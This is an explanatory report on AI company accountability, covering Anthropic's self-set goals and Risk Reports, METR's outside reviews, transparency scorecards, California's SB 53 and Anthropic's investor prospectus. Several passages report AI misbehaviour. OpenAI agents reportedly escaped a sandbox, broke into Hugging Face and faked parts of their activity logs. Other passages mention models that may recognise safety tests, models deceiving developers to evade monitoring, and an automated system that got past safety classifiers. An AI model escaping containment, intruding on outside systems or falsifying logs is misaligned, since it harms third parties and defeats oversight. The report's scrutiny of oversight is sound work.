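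The jailbreak goal had the clearest test. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its classifiers, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them together. The company built an automated system and compared it with the best human submission on eight questions, each against three generations of classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outside contests had taken weeks to months.

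These figures meet the target, but readers can't check how Anthropic scored the attacks. The original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic described used only biological weapons classifiers. The result also ranks the machine against people without showing how well the classifiers resisted attack, since both could have found serious weaknesses or little at all. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account.

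Anthropic's result for its study of extreme security is much harder to assess. The company had promised an inventory of the components it would need, a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, and a simulation of physical security. In October it reported that it had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure lost productivity, but had not focused on physical security. The October update included no cost or timeline estimates. The archive nevertheless lists the goal as "Completed", though the explanation under that label keeps the qualifier "broadly".

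Ten days before the original deadline, Anthropic had moved this goal's date, saying that other security work would do more good. That may have been the right decision. The company has promised to try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them, but an outsider can't easily tell a change of priorities from a missed deadline.

Rewording a goal can greatly change what it requires. Anthropic had promised to update the public version of Claude's constitution, the document describing how its models should behave, within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new text. If that deployment came six months after the internal change, the public could wait nine months for the update instead of three.

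On the rest of this goal, Anthropic admitted that it had made less use of deliberately misaligned models to test its safety arguments than it had intended. It also said it had stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

Some goals are almost impossible to fail. For example, Anthropic intends to publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to, by 15 January 2027. A security goal due in July 2027 requires it to complete only a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. By contrast, anyone will be able to see whether Anthropic has published its proposal on outside evaluators by 15 December 2026.

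None of the seven closed goals required Anthropic to hold back a model or turn away customers. The goals took staff time, and some probably made the company more secure. But Anthropic chose work it already expected to complete, so finishing it is weak evidence that publishing the goals made the company act against its interests.

### What the Risk Reports disclosed

Risk Reports are less comfortable for a company because it can't choose in advance what it will find. Anthropic promised one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. In each report, the company must explain why the benefits justify the risks and list missed Roadmap goals and notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report.

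In the second report, a 186-page document published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also revealed a model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Its argument on misalignment depends partly on tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise those tests more often than the company believes.

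The most serious disclosure concerned Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons. They did not run on conversations involving contractors for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote its February report. It has since revised that report's favourable conclusion about known types of weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

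The February Roadmap had also said that ASL-3 protections covered Anthropic's most powerful models, so an outsider who had read every document would have been misinformed. The error came more from a lack of knowledge than from a lack of candour, so preventing it required someone to inspect the systems, rather than a stricter promise to be honest.

Anthropic's policy called for it to report such departures, but the company wrote that policy itself and outsiders had little chance of discovering the gap. The disclosure persuaded Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to describe them all. His more favourable view assumes that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst.

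### Who checks the Risk Reports

Under version 3.0, Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't properly assess the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could double the pace of AI progress. The company's own officers or governing bodies decide whether a report meets these conditions. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

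Reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous abilities. Their organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers themselves cannot live with its staff or have family or romantic ties to them. In a required review, they see a nearly complete report and may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

The third-party evaluator METR has reviewed parts of both reports. One subject was the danger that automated research speeds up AI development faster than governments or safety teams can respond. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined how the February report dealt with this danger. It drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the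 lines the updated review anticipated. Such a revision would be easy to make, since it would change the report but not the decision to continue.

METR had less access when it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

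A more thorough review followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The dispute was over how Anthropic described the amount by which AI had sped up its research. Its public August report called the speed-up considerable but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than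 two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, which is surely smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Anthropic had argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed. Its August wording also leaned away from declaring one crossed, even though much less now depended on the answer. Readers learned how close the estimate was to 2 only because an outsider had seen the private version.

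Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Its published disagreements are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's objection about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access and METR cannot stop a release. In Bovens's terms, METR can question the company and pass judgement, but someone else has to impose any consequences.

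### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic also grades itself on a much broader promise. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' interests with the public's, although its share prospectus leaves it "wiggle room", as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides success into five "pillars":

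- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- Safe practice is universal among developers, with legal backing.
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- Everyone shares the benefits.

These definitions contain no dates or figures. They describe a good future for the world, which Anthropic could not bring about alone or be blamed for missing in any one year. In the foreword, co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. Anthropic supports its account there with examples of useful work, such as the more than 33,000 serious security flaws that people used Claude to find in widely used software. That figure is some evidence of what the product can do, but it does not show whether Anthropic put the public ahead of its shareholders when their interests conflicted, which its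 legal form is supposed to address. The Long-Term Benefit Trust writes a closing commentary, and Anthropic plans to publish the report annually.

### Honest goals or stricter promises?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They reasoned that breaking the commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators, while a Risk Report that admits a high risk and defends the release anyway would draw less attention. They also object that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to remove from the public version. They think it could have promised more without giving up much, for example by committing to minimum staffing for the Roadmap goals or to board approval before releasing its most capable models.

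They nevertheless came to a more positive view, based on the choices Anthropic would have faced if a pause had become necessary. It could have paused and fallen behind, or used the footnote to continue, which would have tempted it to understate the additional risk. They considered a pause unlikely in any case, and preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

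The August report offers some support for this argument. Anthropic raised one risk rating and withdrew a favourable verdict, and under the new policy neither admission obliged it to stop anything. Anthropic has less reason to hide problems partly because admitting them now has fewer consequences. For the same reason, an admission puts little pressure on the company to change course.

Critics of the change can still reasonably reply that a demanding promise influences a company before it has to be kept, because managers want the safeguards ready in time. This may have happened with the ASL-3 work. Non-binding goals put less pressure on managers. Anthropic could keep its frank reports and add a few firm promises about things it controls. Williams and Freund's suggestions on staffing and board approval would not require it to stop while its rivals continued.

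No other company seems to have closely imitated Anthropic by March 2026. Williams and Freund found that no other leading developer explained its decisions to continue in such a structured way, and they still hoped others would adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps. They also feared that competitors would copy only the weaker commitments. A rival that publishes dated goals gives journalists a list of deadlines it might miss, and it can avoid this by publishing none.

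## Do outside scorecards change what companies do?

Anthropic chooses the goals on which it grades itself. With a scorecard, an outside body chooses the questions, asks the same ones about several companies, and publishes the results side by side. Restaurant grades in Los Angeles worked in much the same way, but inspectors there had the right to inspect the kitchens. People who grade AI companies have no similar right and depend mostly on what the companies publish or volunteer.

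### How three scorecards work

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which they and others build products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer reveals the size of its training data or the results of its risk tests. Two researchers score each company separately, settle their disagreements and send the result to the company, which can contest it or disclose more. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average had fallen to 40.7.

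In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangers and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

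Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (Another passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores cannot average that high.) A company that scored zero may still protect its weights well without disclosing how, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

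The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts used this evidence to grade nine companies. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. The top overall grade was a C+, and no company earned more than a D+ for its plans to control future systems that might match or exceed human abilities.

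| Scorecard | What it measures | Companies | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure about the main model | 13 | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| White House commitments, 2025 | Public evidence of kept promises | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Experts' view of safety practices | 9 | Anthropic, C+ | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

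### What companies disclosed when asked

The clearest sign of influence comes from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For this one, they asked 19 developers to report on each indicator, and 14 agreed. These developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Without that information, the average score would have been about 44, which is 14.2 points lower.

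Some of this information was useful. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that training its model had taken 812 megawatt-hours of electricity, and AI21 Labs released the first model card for its main model. Several companies earned other points easily, by stating that they had not used outside workers to create training data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting machine-written text.

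It is less clear that the scores published in 2023 contributed much to the improvement. Bommasani and colleagues compared the eight developers they had scored before with six newcomers, who averaged only one point less. If companies had mainly feared a second bad score, the gap should have been wider. But the comparison is rough, because all 14 had volunteered and the newcomers could study the earlier questions. Two companies from the first edition, Cohere and Inflection, declined to take part. Some developers said they had joined because customers were asking about transparency.

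Face recognition gives stronger evidence that naming companies can work. Bommasani and colleagues recount that researchers found systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, auditors retested those systems and also tested two from Amazon and Kairos. The three named companies had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the gaps at Amazon and Kairos were about as large as those found at the other three in the first study. The named companies had changed their products, not just their documents. Those changes also improved the products, so the case does not show that bad publicity can make a company accept a loss.

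The Transparency Index may have had a similar but smaller effect on what companies disclose about security. Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies described how they protected their model weights, and credit the Index with prompting some of these disclosures. The improvement on the White House study's results does not measure the Index's effect, because that study covered different companies and used different criteria.

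### Why the average fell in 2025

The Transparency Index average fell by 17.2 points between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers changed both the companies and the questions, so the drop doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive. The average for the nine companies included in both years fell from 55.3 to 49.2. The rest of the decline comes from the five companies that left the Index, which had averaged about 63, and the four that joined, which averaged 21.5.

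| Source of the change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Five companies left | −2.6 points |
| Nine companies' scores changed | −6.1 points |
| Four companies joined | −8.5 points |
| Total | −17.2 points |

About two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from a change in which companies were scored. Of the nine companies that stayed, seven lost points and two gained. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while AI21 Labs, Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost fewer than ten. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16.

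Even the 6.1 points do not measure withdrawal alone, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, often making them stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point for saying that its model generated text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The researchers also had to write the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had prepared their own the year before. Among the seven companies that submitted reports in both years, the average score fell by less than two points, although five of them scored lower.

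Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but a year later it didn't name a provider. AI21 Labs withheld the size of its training data and the energy and carbon figures it had given before. Meta had disclosed how many chips it used to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, not the number of chips. It also published no technical report for Llama 4.

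Wan and colleagues present these cases as examples, not a full count, so it is impossible to say how much of the 6.1 points they explain. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) mentions the new criteria, but its title is more confident than the average can support. The evidence of withdrawal is in the individual cases and the companies' declining cooperation. The share of companies agreeing to submit reports fell from 74% (14 of 19) to 30% (seven of 23), according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre that helped create the Index.

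### Why the largest developers finish in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. They belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one. This seems plausible, since coming last can be embarrassing and few people choose a chatbot based on whether its developer publishes a list of training data.

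The three companies at the top, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask how the developer made the model. Interviews reported in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) support this explanation. Developers often gave low priority to disclosing information such as their data sources and costs, unless doing so helped to sell the product or satisfy a regulator.

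A company with a middling total can also be open about some subjects and disclose almost nothing about others. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned full marks for describing safeguards that customers can use, but no more than three of the 34 points for the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Companies can have financial reasons to keep those resources secret. Google told the researchers that exact computing figures could reveal trade secrets, and copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to list their data sources. IBM probably had less to lose by being open, since it put the total cost of one of its models at about $10 million.

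The five companies might have scored alike even if none of them cared about the ranking, because they have similar businesses and face similar legal risks. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. The same five and Microsoft took the top six places in the study of White House commitments. Many of that study's indicators concern testing and safety reporting, which large developers already publish a lot about. A company's rank therefore depends heavily on whether the questions cover anything it wants to keep secret.

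### Companies can decline to answer

To fill gaps in the public record, the Future of Life Institute sends each company 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of new models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered in 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, which had responded to every earlier edition. The five companies that answered ranked above the four that did not.

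Answering the survey can raise a company's grade directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and the answers give reviewers more to credit. But companies with better practices may also be more willing to answer. The Transparency Index suggests that both explanations are partly right. Companies that prepared their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, against 25 for those whose reports the researchers had to write. The first group also averaged 4.6 points out of six, against 3.5 for the second, on six indicators where preparing a report made no difference, such as publishing terms of use.

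A company that expects a poor grade loses little by refusing to help, since it would have ranked low anyway. Of the companies that declined to join the Transparency Index, one said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

Companies that do cooperate sometimes reveal unflattering facts. For example, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, according to the Future of Life Institute. That matters because some risks, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work, can arise before any customer has access.

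### What a good score proves

Critics say scorecards reward paperwork. A company can earn a transparency point by publishing a terrible test result. Bommasani and colleagues accept that companies may game the scores or use openness to deflect harder questions. They also found that developers tended to disclose whatever was easiest. In 2024, 12 of the 14 developers described their model's risks, but only five reported evaluating unintentional harm and only four reported evaluating intentional harm.

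Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-made images and sound, largely because those that made no such products received the points automatically. Meta earned a child-safety point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitments were too vague for a stricter test.

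Better scoring can address part of this objection. The reviewers for the Safety Index consider incidents as well as policies. They gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images, including of minors. They also marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though its whistleblowing policy was reasonable. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot check what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true, so a company that lies convincingly could still get a good grade.

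Another complaint is that the institute, which selects the reviewers, also campaigns on AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute had recruited public figures, from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, to sign a statement against work that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Endorsing that statement is one of the 37 indicators. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated may reasonably object to losing marks for saying so.

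This probably has little effect on the companies' ranking. Leaving out the area most concerned with extreme future risks and converting the other five letter grades to numbers raises Anthropic's average to about 2.8, or a B−, but the top four companies and the bottom three keep their places. The reviewers also disagree on some points. One criticised the usual focus on a few dangerous abilities as too narrow and out of touch with deaths that have already occurred. Still, people who worry about catastrophe may also grade a company's testing and safety policies more harshly, and removing one area does not correct for that.

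Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models (eNCA, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*). Mistral is known for open-weight models, which some indicators do put at a disadvantage. One indicator is whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model.

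However, openness cannot explain all of Mistral's result, because the company could have published a safety framework or answered the survey without changing how it releases its models. Developers of open models do not score poorly on every scorecard either. On the Transparency Index, they outscored other developers on average in 2025, and Mistral's own score fell to 18 when the researchers assessed one of its closed models.

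### What companies disclose after release

Many of these indicators concern what a developer does before launch. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what 13 organisations disclose about their models' effects after launch. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 papers, websites and other documents. It looked at four practices: sharing usage data, supporting research into effects on society, reporting incidents and rule-breaking, and sharing user feedback. The assessment divided these into 19 more specific activities (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

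The leading organisations had made significant progress on sharing usage data but only moderate progress on reporting incidents. The rest of the field had made limited progress on incident reporting. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how common serious incidents and other harms are. For instance, developers report child sexual abuse material, but it is unknown how common other misuse is.

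Companies have much more commercial reason to publish figures on how useful people find their products than on how many people those products have harmed. Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels, where a regulator may be able to act on it but customers and journalists cannot. Developers of open-weight models also often cannot see what people do with a model after downloading it.

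### Where scorecards fall on the scale

Scorecards have clearly reached the second of the four steps, because outsiders notice them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the July grades to report that companies were weakening their commitments, and legislators drew on the Transparency Index when they wrote disclosure rules. Scorecards reached the third step, a change that takes companies little effort, when companies released information in 2024. Such changes are easy to reverse, and AI21 Labs has since reversed one.

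These scorecards report no case of a company delaying a release or giving up sales because of a grade. Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place after withdrawing its pause commitment, although the reviewers criticised the decision. They also found that companies still rarely set numerical danger thresholds, a weakness earlier editions had identified. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but it may have done so because legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe.

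Buyers could give companies more reason to care about their scores. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments use their purchasing power to set standards for transparency. If a government department refused to buy from developers that withheld their risk tests, a company would have to weigh keeping its tests secret against losing the contract.

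## Does a legal duty to disclose make a difference?

A company can decline to answer a scorecard's questions, as xAI did in 2026, but a disclosure law removes that choice. In September 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American disclosure law for the most advanced AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the Toxics Release Inventory, SB 53 makes publication compulsory, but it lets each company decide how to assess danger, whereas the inventory required every factory to count the same thing.

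### Which companies SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Because the threshold is based on revenue, a developer that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue would not have to publish a safety framework.

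SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control. Many harms fall outside this definition, including the sexualised images that lowered xAI's score in the AI Safety Index.

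### What the public sees and what only officials see

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessments, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

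Every frontier developer must publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, by the day it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the role of third-party evaluators. A system card can contain all of this. Companies may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must generally describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

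Some of the most important information goes to the state instead of the public.

| Information | Who supplies it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed every year, with changes published within 30 days |
| Release report | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
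| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |
| Anonymised totals of incidents and staff reports | State agencies | Legislature and governor | Every year from 2027 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count as critical:

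- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

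California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, internal-use summaries or staff disclosures, because the legislature reasoned that they could contain information that threatens public safety. As a result, when the public hears of no incidents, it can't tell whether there were none, a company reported one in confidence, or a company broke the law by not reporting one.

### Penalties and protection for staff

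SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it for breaking the law.

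According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. In the earlier invented example, a company stood to gain $300 million by releasing a model before its safeguards were ready. Even if the state were certain to find out and sue, it would have to prove more than 300 violations for the fines to exceed that gain. A lawsuit could still hurt the company in other ways, for example by exposing embarrassing internal documents.

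Staff may be the best source of evidence for such a lawsuit. The law forbids companies to silence or punish "covered" employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list journalists as recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

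The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. But an engineer outside the safety team who sees a serious danger that breaks no law may have less protection.

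### Similar rules elsewhere

New York and Illinois have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that this is the right way to begin, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act.

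| Rule | Date and status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks, and incident reports to the state within 72 hours |
| Illinois law | Enacted by October 2026 | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025 and voluntary. The legal duties behind it began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them in August 2026 | Safety frameworks and model reports, which go mainly to the EU's AI Office |

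*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies have sometimes delayed or withheld new models in the EU and the UK. Companies lose revenue when they do this, so if disclosure rules caused the delays, they led companies to make a costly change. But companies launching in Europe also have to consider privacy, copyright and competition law, and some may have delayed simply because they launched in their largest market first.

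### "Trust but verify"

California based its approach on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the reasoning. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may be hurt. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they need to avoid both. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check what the companies say, and legislators can use the results to write better rules. Similarly, legislators and regulators were the keenest users of the Toxics Release Inventory.

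SB 53 is weak on checking whether companies comply. The Carnegie report says California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group ARI, argues that the state cannot systematically verify compliance and must rely on news reports, tips from staff and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports this criticism, since it requires companies to submit documents but gives no official the right to inspect their systems.

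Legislators had considered stronger checks. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them too. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that two newer California laws create a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors and, from 2029, a register of people who audit AI, but neither requires developers to have an audit.

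The Carnegie report defends SB 53 as a first step. Its contributors know the subject well, and some have since joined organizations that the law regulates or that help administer it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that one author now works for Anthropic and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI, both of which the law regulates. Another author now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which helps administer the law.

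### The first year of SB 53

Large developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards, so the law has only modestly changed what the public can read. Meta published a fuller framework as legal deadlines approached, possibly because of them. Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary". The state can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but not necessarily for breaking promises in another document. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, but it did not prevent the withdrawal.

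The first prominent complaint came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber risk, and its framework requires models with that rating to have special safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and similar behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

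OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, and that it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified this earlier. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them as needed. Fortune reported that the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

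The dispute shows the main advantage and weakness of SB 53. Before 2026, critics could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise. Under the law, they could accuse it of breaking the law and take the case to an official who could sue. But OpenAI had written the rule it was accused of breaking, and could defend itself by explaining what it had meant. Companies therefore still have the same reason to make vague promises.

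A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A state official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. There were no known deaths or injuries, and the damage was evidently far below $1 billion. That leaves only the fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

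KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The statute's wording seems less clear, because the exception is for tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. The state could still reasonably have decided that the deception did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even if the law had required disclosure, OpenAI would have had to tell only the state. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

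At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. No company is known to have paid a penalty under the law. When California sued OpenAI in November, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page.

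The attack may lead to a stricter law. In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how California might require independent verification and expand incident reporting, according to Moses. OpenAI's request put it at little disadvantage, because a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

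### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public have a much older duty to disclose. They must describe the risks to investors in a prospectus filed with the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 were about risks, including the possibility that AI systems could act harmfully on their own.

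Anthropic then revised what it had written about the speed of its research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. The original warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold had been met, and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

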